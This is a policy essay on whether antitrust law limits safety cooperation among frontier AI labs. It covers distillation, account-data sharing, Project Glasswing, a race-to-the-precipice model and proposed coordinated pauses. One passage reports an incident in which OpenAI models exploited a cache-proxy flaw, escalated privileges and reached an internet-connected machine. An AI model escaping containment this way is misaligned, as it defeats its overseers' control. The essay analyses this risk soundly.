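The campaigns are hard to catch because they averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach, and the questions themselves may not look suspicious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in the same month as the disclosures, lists the common methods, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning on a hard science problem, to improve a draft chain of reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. Ordinary customers do all of these things. The Forum is particularly concerned about advanced coding skills, which could make a distilled model useful for cyber attacks while it retains little, if any, of the original's safety training.

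On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. They already had a channel for this in the Forum's year-old information-sharing agreement. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, and no public document lists what the companies exchanged. The sharing appears to have been limited to detection, since the Forum's director testified in June that members had not discussed how to counter distillation.

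### What account data would help

Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has identified four kinds of data that labs could usefully share. These kinds of data differ in how much they would reveal to a competitor.

| Data | How it could help | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as reused payment details | Links accounts that the same network opened at several labs | Who a lab's customers are |
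| Network origins, such as internet addresses | Exposes proxy services that hide where users are | Little, unless an address identifies a company |
| Behavioural patterns, such as the timing and volume of requests | Separates automated collection from ordinary use | How heavily customers use a product, and so how much demand there is |
| Hashed prompts, which are fingerprints computed from the text | Shows that several labs received the same prompt without disclosing it | Little, but a slightly reworded prompt can produce a different fingerprint |

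Pooling the data matters because a distiller can split its questions among labs, and a network that divides them equally among three looks a third of its actual size to each. But the most useful data overlap with customer lists and sales figures. The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cyber threats did not cover information that might reveal business details or affect prices, and FDD argues that this gap has made AI firms cautious. The firms fear that a large exchange of user data, some of which they also use to set prices, could lead to prosecution.

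Labs could avoid most of the problem by sharing less. Each lab could report only which accounts it had closed for fraud, without saying how much those accounts had paid. A neutral organisation could also receive the data and tell a lab only when one of its accounts matched a reported one. A list of fraudulent accounts is close to what the cement makers exchanged, so the legal argument for sharing it looks good even without new guidance.

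An agreement to refuse service to distillers would be harder to defend, because the refused customers are competitors. Americans who use cheap Chinese models could complain that the leading labs had combined to weaken those models. The dress designers' case would also count against the labs, because that boycott too was aimed at copying. Sokhansanj argues that distillation does not fit copyright or patent law and is very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim. He thinks the best legal target is the use of false identities and other tricks to get around a lab's controls. The labs would therefore be safer legally if they shared information about fraudulent access without trying to enforce a collective ban on learning from their models' outputs.

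Better screening would still miss some distillation. Foreign developers have begun buying logs of other people's conversations with the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accounts that produced those conversations are legitimate, so a shared list of fraudulent accounts would not catch them. Toner adds that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity and hinder normal commercial use.

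### Limited rollouts in parallel

A lab can also slow distillation by giving a new model only to trusted partners at first. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is examining whether this could help American labs rebuild some of their lead, according to Just Security. Labs with comparable models would all have to do this, because a distiller needs access to only one of them. If one lab restricts its model for six months and another restricts a similar model for one month, the distiller waits only one month.

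A lab that restricts its model on its own therefore gives up six months of ordinary sales for one month of protection. An agreement among labs would fix this, but, like an agreed release date, it would keep several products from most customers for a set period. The labs would also have to choose which customers count as trusted, so the agreement might look like a group boycott as well as an output restriction. They could argue that the restriction was narrow and temporary and that some customers still had access, but the engineers' case makes the security benefit a weak defence by itself. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would protect such cooperation under certain conditions.

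Governments can lead labs to restrict access in similar ways without an agreement among the labs. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, while Anthropic had already restricted Mythos on its own initiative. If officials asked each lab separately and each decided separately, the labs would be acting in parallel but without an agreement. They could undermine that independence by calling one another to ask what they had told the government.

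A government order is more reliable than a request but can be blunt. According to Hale's *'Way out of line'* (2026), a June 2026 order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all users, and a lawsuit against the government followed. The export controls on the models lasted 18 days. Restricting access may not have been enough in any case, since Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model.

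### How much distillation adds to the threat

The case for a strong response depends on how much distillation has helped those who use it. Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that distillation lets foreign states advance their own AI faster and lets criminals use openly released copies without safeguards. He also testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12–18 months and that distillation had helped cut this lead to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in cyber capabilities, where the gap between closed and openly available models fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

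Neither comparison shows how much of the change distillation caused. Chinese labs have talented researchers, and they can obtain American methods through hacking, insiders and staff who change jobs. Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation and that it helps Chinese labs. But she thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American labs so closely. Distillation supplies data for part of the training process and cannot reproduce a whole model.

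DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models but had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's report, and Sokhansanj suggests that its use of Claude may have been close to normal industry practice. Elon Musk testified in his suit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure, however. If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would supply about 32 billion tokens, roughly 1% of a training collection of two trillion words. But developers teach reasoning and coding late in training, with much smaller and more carefully chosen data sets, so a few hundred thousand good examples could matter. Anthropic also counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and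 Innovation to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, and whether models that anyone can already download would help attackers just as much.

This uncertainty would matter in court because the labs also have a commercial reason to stop distillation. US authorities estimate that distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. A plaintiff would say the labs were protecting that revenue, and the labs would struggle to answer without good evidence on the security threat. The evidence justifies sharing reports of fraudulent accounts, which burdens honest users little, but it is much weaker support for withholding several labs' models from most of the public.

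### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known example of restricted access. In April 2026 the company announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model to selected partners to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Cisco, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

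Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Giving defenders a head start makes sense, since attackers who get a similar model later can't use a flaw that a company has already fixed.

Madhavi Singh, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, argues that Glasswing could violate Section 1 because it brings together many powerful companies, some of them direct competitors, to exchange technical data and best practices in private. This could align their conduct in ways that hurt outsiders. Singh also thinks a court might see the exclusion of other companies as a concerted refusal to deal, which could be per se illegal. Google can use Mythos to repair its browser while makers of rival browsers cannot, and the security company CrowdStrike gets a tool that its smaller competitors lack.

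The refusal-to-deal argument depends on who chose the partners. A company may generally decide whom to supply, and in NYNEX v. Discon (1998) the Supreme Court limited the per se rule on boycotts to agreements among direct competitors. According to public descriptions of Glasswing, Anthropic selected its own customers. Singh refers to a collective decision to exclude outsiders, but there is no public evidence that Google or CrowdStrike influenced who else received access. Her argument would be much stronger if partners gained a veto over their rivals' access.

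Singh's concern about information sharing is more persuasive, because the partners compete in cloud computing, operating systems and browsers. The 2014 statement treated technical information such as reports of software flaws as low risk, but "best practices" could cover almost anything, including when to release a repaired product or what to charge for security. A written limit on the subjects partners may discuss would address much of this concern. Singh also wants Anthropic to ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement.

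She also mentions critics who see the secrecy around Mythos as marketing, and recalls that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of harms that never occurred on a large scale. The comparison is now weak evidence about cyber risk, given what newer models did to Hugging Face in July, but it is still a fair warning about motives. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, it quietly reduced the model's performance for customers who were building their own AI, then agreed to notify them after a backlash. Officially, this was to stop adversaries and rival labs from using the model to improve their own, but some developers suspected that Anthropic was protecting its own products.

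Excluding outsiders also creates a safety risk, because a small software maker without access may be left with flaws that its larger rivals have found and fixed. Anthropic reduced this problem in June by adding 150 partners in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as energy, water and health, according to Boursorama's *IA : Anthropic rend son moteur ultra-performant Mythos accessible à l'UE*. Insider.gr's *Σε πάνω από 15 νέες χώρες ανοίγει τα «φτερά» του το Mythos* reported that new partners first had to meet security requirements. Each new partner extends the protection but also gives thieves another place to try to steal access.

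OpenAI has a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, that also gives security specialists advanced capabilities. The legal position would change if the two labs agreed on a single list of approved users, because direct competitors would then be acting together to shut out any company left off it. They could reduce the risk by asking an independent body to publish criteria for a trustworthy defender, such as secure storage and verified staff, which each lab would then apply separately. An applicant rejected by one lab could still try the other, whether or not the rejection was justified.

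## Whether the excluded subjects matter most for catastrophic risk

Unlike the ban on discussing prices, keeping release dates and thresholds off the agenda could cost safety bodies a great deal. The case for a coordinated slowdown implies that these subjects matter most for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI contributes to mass deaths or escapes human control. The argument has five premises:

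1. Racing among labs raises the risk of a catastrophe.
2. One lab's restraint does little to lower that risk.
3. Effective restraint needs an agreement among labs on timing or thresholds.
4. An industry safety body is a workable place to make the agreement.
5. The exclusions stop safety bodies from making it.

Even if all five are true, they don't quite establish the conclusion, because an agreement to slow down could be valuable and still do less good than the testing and threat reports that competition law allows.

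### Racing and catastrophic risk

Companies make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, argue that these incentives are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may overestimate it. Many victims of an AI disaster would never have bought the product. The threat of damages also deters a company less once the harm exceeds what it could pay.

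Competition further weakens the incentives for safety work. If one lab cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure already make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs.

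This argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, that several companies are competing for the lead, and that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues consider the profit assumption an unrealistic worst case. They also accept that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' work. Distillation makes copying easier, which should reduce the reward for being first. Using models to build their successors could increase that reward, because the leading lab would have the best tool for extending its lead.

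Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

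Each team balances a better chance of winning against a greater chance that its victory ends in disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams does best with a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that is above 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, both choose 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas, also with μ = 1.

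| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all of these cases, and less enmity makes it safer. Surprisingly, knowledge also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

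Complete ignorance is safest in the race model, which is awkward for people who want labs to share more about their unreleased systems. But labs already know their own capabilities, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns. In those columns, sharing helps when enmity is moderate and makes no difference when enmity is at its maximum. At higher values of μ, sharing between labs with high enmity does harm.

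AI companies may be less hostile to each other than their public rivalry suggests. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. A company that owns part of its rival loses less if the rival wins. Antitrust authorities distrust such holdings for much the same reason.

In all three information cases, the most capable team wins the race, just as it would if every team chose complete safety. An agreement on precautions would therefore remove the danger without changing the winner, which is the best theoretical argument for cooperation.

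The percentages are useless as forecasts because the model has a single finish line and assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Direct evidence that racing makes real labs less safe is mostly testimony. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He has inside knowledge, but his statement doesn't show how much of the risk comes from competition and how much would remain if one careful company had no competitors. Racing plausibly makes labs less safe, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

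### What one lab can do alone

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, rejects the idea that the leading labs need anyone's permission to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post of 13 September, which told Amodei and Altman, "You guys are the frontier." Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most advanced models. In his view, slowing down is good business because they face huge product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyber attack, and because customers want reliable models after the Hugging Face incident.

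In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs took nearly the opposite position in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on the pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger).

The signatories, who included Amodei and Pachocki, disagreed about what should follow, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than panic in a crisis. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so the statement did not come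 only from dissenting staff.

The race model gives Sacks some support if it is extended to a case that Armstrong and colleagues did not work out. Suppose the two teams have full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, and one publicly commits to complete safety. If its rival keeps its safety level at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. But the rival now needs to gamble less to win, so its best safety level rises to about 0.82, which reduces the chance of disaster to about 12%. The careful team then wins a third of the races instead of half.

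The benefit almost disappears when there are many rivals. If one of five teams commits to complete safety, the other four keep racing one another, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 75%. So the premise that one lab's restraint does little holds in a crowded race but may not hold between two labs.

A lab's restraint helps only until its competitors catch up. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If open-model developers kept up their pace, Anthropic and OpenAI could both stop for about four months before someone else had a model as dangerous as theirs. They would have longer if those developers depend heavily on distilling their models. Either way, a lab can do more alone than its executives suggest, but a pause would probably be too short to solve a hard research problem.

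### Whether restraint needs an agreement

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make mutual restraint between companies more likely: they trust one another to reciprocate, gain more from joint restraint, lose less if they hold back and a rival doesn't, gain less if a rival holds back and they don't, and fear a bad outcome if nobody holds back. Several of these conditions can change without an agreement.

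In the two-lab game used earlier, each lab gains $15 million by testing for only 30 days, whatever its rival does, so trust alone cannot change its choice. But suppose customers and regulators imposed a $20 million penalty on a lab that hurried while its rival waited. Each lab would then do better to wait if it were more than 75% sure its rival would too. Public opinion could lead to such a penalty, and published testing records could give each lab much of the confidence it needs to wait.

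Safety bodies can take up most of what Askell and colleagues recommend, which includes companies correcting false beliefs about AI risk, doing research together and letting outsiders see more of their work. But Askell and colleagues also define responsible development to include delaying a system until it is shown to be safe and abandoning projects that are too dangerous. Labs can learn from joint research when they ought to delay, but they would still have a commercial reason to go ahead.

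The value of an agreement therefore depends on the danger. The table covers four ways in which advanced AI could lead to a catastrophe.

| Risk pathway | Useful cooperation that is largely open | Useful cooperation that is excluded or legally risky | Which probably matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Common tests of how much a model helps a novice; warnings about closed accounts; standards for checking customers | Joint refusal to serve unverified users; agreed responses when a model crosses a threshold | Open cooperation, except against a lab that screens carelessly |
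| Cyber attack | Reports of flaws, attacks and ways around safeguards; early access for defenders, if each lab arranges its own | A common delay to give defenders time to fix flaws | Open cooperation |
| Loss of control | Incident reports; shared methods of containment and monitoring; joint alignment research | An agreement to stop training or internal use until control methods improve | Excluded cooperation, if current methods are inadequate |
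| AI-run AI research | Shared ways of measuring how much research AI does | Limits on how fast labs improve models, or how soon they use one to build the next | Excluded cooperation |

Labs can do much to prevent biological misuse just by sharing information, because no lab profits from helping someone make a pathogen. A lab that learns of a dangerous customer or a gap in its safeguards has strong reason to act. Agreements between labs would add most where precautions cost money, as customer screening does.

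Threat reports have an extra advantage against cyber attacks. Fixing a flaw protects against attacks using any model, including Chinese models and models anyone can download, while a common delay restrains only the companies that agree to it. A delay would still help by giving companies time to install fixes for the many flaws that models such as Mythos have found.

Labs can reduce some loss-of-control risks without agreeing on any date. In the Hugging Face incident, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy, gained extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access. Other labs can check their own test environments for similar weaknesses. But better containment would not solve the underlying problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and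 was not clearly on track to find one. If he is right, labs have no finished method to share, and they need more time.

The case for an agreement is strongest for research run by AI systems. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. If AI systems take over the rest of the work too, each new generation could arrive before safety researchers have understood the last. Reporting flaws cannot fix that, because the danger comes from the speed. Every lab also has a strong private reason to continue, so voluntary restraint is likely to fail here first.

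### Whether an industry body could deliver it

An agreement made in the Frontier Model Forum would not bind SpaceXAI, any Chinese developer, or anyone running a model whose weights are already public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the common objection in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He goes too far in treating a pause as worthless unless everybody joins, since a pause by the leaders alone would delay the most dangerous models by roughly the length of their lead. But the members of an industry body could delay those models by only months, and the researchers who want a pause may need years.

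Verification is a harder problem. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement acknowledges that the tools for coordinating across the frontier do not yet exist. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly, and that without a clear line rivals can't tell when to respond. A lab could honestly believe it had paused while a rival thought one of its experiments broke the rules.

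The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside labs could help if the labs trusted them. Sacks claims that METR is "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that charity works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This doesn't show that METR's work is biased, and METR publicly investigated the Hugging Face incident. But for an evaluator to enforce a pact between rivals, OpenAI would have to believe that it would neither leak OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic nor go easy on Anthropic. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which raises a familiar conflict of interest because Accenture is paid by the company it inspects.

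The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's safety body, inspects plants and spreads good practice among competing operators. Askell and colleagues consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary program. They suggest this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the nuclear program and impose meaningful penalties. An AI safety body has no comparable regulator behind it, so if it adopted a pause now, it would probably resemble the chemical program more than the nuclear one.

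Amodei seems to agree that voluntary action is second best. His September essay called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it also covers "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But a legal rule would have its own problems. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators may struggle to measure how dangerous a system is, that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, and that regulation may be too slow to keep up with the technology. An industry body could supply some of the missing expertise without making the agreement itself.

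### The incumbency objection

A pause could also protect the companies that propose it. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, the Canadian AI company's chief executive, calls Amodei's proposal a cartel and compares it to American credit rating. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission chose three rating firms for its capital rules but never published criteria by which others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The firms took payment from the companies whose securities they rated, and later gave subprime mortgage securities their highest rating.

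Gomez's comparison is a better argument about evaluators than about pauses, since a pause doesn't need a closed list of approved inspectors. He also competes with the labs he criticises. But according to Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, he considers the risks real and wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry.

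Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objects to combining new regulation with an antitrust exemption. He told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both, The Indian Express reported. The regulation would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let existing companies coordinate. If a compulsory audit cost $20 million, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a startup with $100 million in revenue would spend 20%.

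The labs' finances give them another motive. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion and expects OpenAI to lose about $14 billion this year. A joint pause in training would cut one of their largest expenses and keep rivals from using the time to get ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse. But they also propose a structure for safety talks, so they don't want to end discussion of the subject.

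In August, before his essay, Amodei answered the general charge that regulation protects incumbents. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that this "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies.

His answer is right as far as it goes, but he can't avoid the difficulty that the safer kind of pause is also the one a cartel would choose. If only Anthropic and OpenAI stop, smaller companies catch up, the incumbents lose their lead, and a follower produces the same dangerous model a few months later. If every company must stop when its model reaches a certain capability, that risk is lower, but nobody can overtake the incumbents.

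A pause therefore has to be judged by its details rather than by motives. Labs could easily abuse a pause that ends when the leading labs feel ready, but they would find it hard to use one as a cartel if its end condition were published and set by someone else. The incumbency objection is a strong reason not to let a few large labs set the terms by themselves, but it is no reason to think a pause would fail to reduce the risk.

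### What the exclusions protect

The exclusions may also be good for safety, because without them no company's lawyers would allow the meetings. A rule against discussing release dates reassures companies wary of antitrust law that they can send engineers to talk about pathogens and software flaws.

Adding pauses to the agenda could endanger this work. If two members delayed models soon after the Forum discussed pauses, plaintiffs would demand its records, and members might then stop sending threat reports through it. Trust between the companies would suffer too. Askell and colleagues describe such trust as self-reinforcing, so years of ordinary technical cooperation may be the best preparation for a more demanding agreement.

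This is a good argument for keeping pause negotiations out of routine technical meetings while the law is unsettled, but not out of every meeting. Labs could hold the negotiations separately, with different staff and a government official present, and keep the existing channels as they are. Some companies may already be less cautious than the argument assumes. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it.

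### The claim that survives

The excluded subjects are probably the most important ones if AI systems begin to run AI research before anyone knows how to control them. Labs would then need to limit their speed together, and technical cooperation alone would not give them a reason to do it. The excluded subjects are probably not the most important ones for biological misuse or cyberattacks, because shared tests and warnings can help a great deal there and an agreement would leave out many of the suppliers that attackers could use.

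Even in that case, an industry body could not provide the whole remedy. The agreement would need outside inspectors, penalties and some power over companies that refused to join, and a government is much better placed to supply these. The exclusions therefore do less harm than preventing a pause would. They make it harder for the labs to work out in advance what should trigger a pause, how outsiders could check it and when it should end. That work would help a government act quickly if it decided to impose one.

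## Evidence on how much the exclusions bind

An exclusion binds if removing it would change what the labs do. If two labs would never have agreed to a joint delay, a rule against discussing one does not bind, however strict it is. The evidence consists of testimony, mostly from people with a stake in the answer, and a few years of conduct.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Labs may not be cooperating because the law forbids it, because uncertainty about the law deters cooperation that is in fact legal (the chilling effect), or because they do not want to help their rivals and use the law as an excuse.

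A lab's refusal to cooperate looks the same from outside whether the reason is antitrust risk or competition. Suppose two labs consider testing their containment methods together, and each expects the test to save it $2 million by preventing accidents. Their lawyers see a 1% chance of losing an antitrust suit, with damages of $100 million that the court would triple. The expected legal cost is $3 million, so both labs decline. If official guidance cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost would fall to $1.5 million and the test would go ahead. But if the test would also give the rival an engineering advantage that costs the first lab $5 million, that lab would decline even with no legal risk, and it could still show a cautious memo from its lawyers to anyone who asked.

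The explanations do make different predictions about other things.

| What to look at | If the law forbids it | If uncertainty chills it | If rivalry prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of flaws and threats, which is probably legal | Labs do it | Labs do less of it than the law allows | Labs do it when it gives nothing away |
| Cooperation that would earn every lab money | Missing only where it is illegal | Missing or timid where the law is unclear | Goes ahead |
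| Joint limits on training or release | Missing until Congress changes the law | Missing until labs get firm assurances | Missing even if the law changes |
| One lab holding back alone | Possible | Possible | Rare or brief |
| Reassurance from officials | Little effect | More cooperation | Little effect |

The explanation may differ by subject. A lab could be too nervous to share account data, legally barred from agreeing on a release date with a rival, and unwilling to show that rival its best training methods.

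### The testimony on distillation

Distillation is a good test because the leading American labs all lose money when outsiders copy their models. If rivalry were the only obstacle to cooperation, the labs should have acted together quickly.

Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that Forum members had not discussed how to counter distillation. He explained that many different companies held the information needed to counter it. Members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Meserole raised the subject himself after Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked what leverage China would gain if its models became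 embedded in the world's software.

Meserole has an interest in the matter because his members fund the Forum and would gain from a joint defence against distillers, and because a looser reading of the law would give his organisation more to do. But he knows what the members discuss, and he was admitting that they had done less than they might have. In his written testimony, which was milder, he asked for guidance on what security information companies may share.

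The part about identifying distillation points to a chilling effect, because a technical discussion of how to spot a fraudulent account is very different from an agreement among labs. The silence about countermeasures is harder to interpret. An obvious joint countermeasure is for every lab to refuse the same customers, which could be an illegal boycott, so the lawyers may have been right.

The chill was not complete. Two months before the hearing, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation. The Just Security article therefore overstates when it says that US companies are not collaborating to stop it. The article's main evidence is a quoted remark by Meserole, which is more careful than the article's summary.

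Rivalry can't be ruled out completely as an explanation here either. Labs may not want rivals to see data about their customers, and a lab that is unusually good at catching distillers has less reason to share its methods, since the distillers it turns away will probably go to a competitor. Still, this case is the best evidence that legal worries have held back cooperation the labs had commercial reasons to want.

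### Cautious lawyers

Evidence about the labs' own lawyers is indirect. According to Just Security, employees of some leading developers often say off the record that in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. That account passed from lawyers to employees to the contributor who reported it. Employees may also find it easier to blame the legal department than to admit that their chief executive doesn't want to help a rival.

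The contributors disclose that they helped develop the antitrust bill now before Congress, and concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

Whether an exchange between companies is lawful depends on its details, so a lawyer needs time to review it, and a busy researcher may decide that asking isn't worth the trouble. Legal caution then prevents the exchange without anyone refusing it, and no record of the lost exchange exists. A startup with one lawyer, or none, would be affected more than Google.

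The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to allow significant cooperation between the labs' ordinary employees without guidance or a safe harbour. The agencies issued no guidance, and that December they withdrew their existing general guidelines. Yet the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer.

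The prediction was therefore too pessimistic about cooperation in general, though it may have been right about ordinary employees. The Forum's agreement took about a year of work with lawyers, which is very different from a researcher calling a counterpart at another lab about a flaw found that morning.

The same sequence of events weakens the claim that withdrawing the guidelines did much damage. Cooperation between the labs grew in the following months, although it might have grown faster with the guidelines in place. Anthropic also asked the US government for guidance on safety coordination in 2023, while the guidelines were still in force, so the guidelines cannot have given the company all the reassurance it wanted.

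### What the requests for an exemption reveal

The labs' request that Congress exempt them from the law is some evidence that they believe it stands in their way, since a company that uses a law as an excuse does not usually ask Congress to suspend it. The evidence is weak, because the labs would also have commercial reasons to want an exemption, and a lab could ask for one expecting to be turned down and then blame the government for the lack of a slowdown. Hanley and Rao, who call the request a ruse, work for an anti-monopoly group and would be inclined to distrust any company that made one.

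Amodei's waiver would have covered only conversations, whereas the broad exemption that Koenig reported would cover a coordinated slowdown. If the labs were just unsure whether conversations were legal, a short statement from the agencies would be enough. Asking for the broad exemption suggests that their lawyers think a joint slowdown is probably illegal under current law. It is also consistent with the suspicion that the labs want more freedom than safety requires.

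### Those who say the law leaves room

Some of the testimony points the other way, including some from a lab. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said at a Washington briefing the week after Amodei's essay that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development, Asianet Newsable reported, citing Bloomberg.

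Lehane could hardly have said otherwise, because the talks were already under way and admitting that they needed a waiver would have been close to admitting that they were illegal. He was also in town to see lawmakers about AI legislation that OpenAI supported. The talks themselves are stronger evidence than his legal opinion of them, since they began before the essay, without any new guidance, between companies that compete fiercely.

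Lehane and Amodei seem to disagree about whether safety conversations need a waiver. Amodei thought some did, while Lehane, whose company had been holding such conversations with Anthropic, thought his did not. They may have had different conversations in mind. If they did not, two well-advised companies were reading the same law differently, as one would expect if the legal uncertainty is real. They may not disagree about a slowdown, since Lehane's remark did not cover one.

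Former and current officials also see room for cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued in September that legitimate safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", as Mondaq quotes him. Kanter led the division when it withdrew the collaboration guidelines, so he has some reason to say that companies can manage without them. His answer also doesn't settle which collaborations are legitimate, which is what the labs want to know.

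Kanter added that AI firms don't need to coordinate to make safe products. That is true of most products, but it doesn't address the labs' main complaint, that companies that take longer over safety lose customers to those that don't.

Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He suggested that existing law could accommodate safety coordination and mentioned the government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a model. These are the most practical of the official remarks, because a lab that sincerely wanted clarity could describe a specific project to Woodward and ask what he thought of it.

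A lab might still hesitate, because a meeting does not commit the division to anything and private plaintiffs could sue regardless. Woodward also may not run the division for long. The previous head stepped down in February, and Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the job in July, according to The Legal 500.

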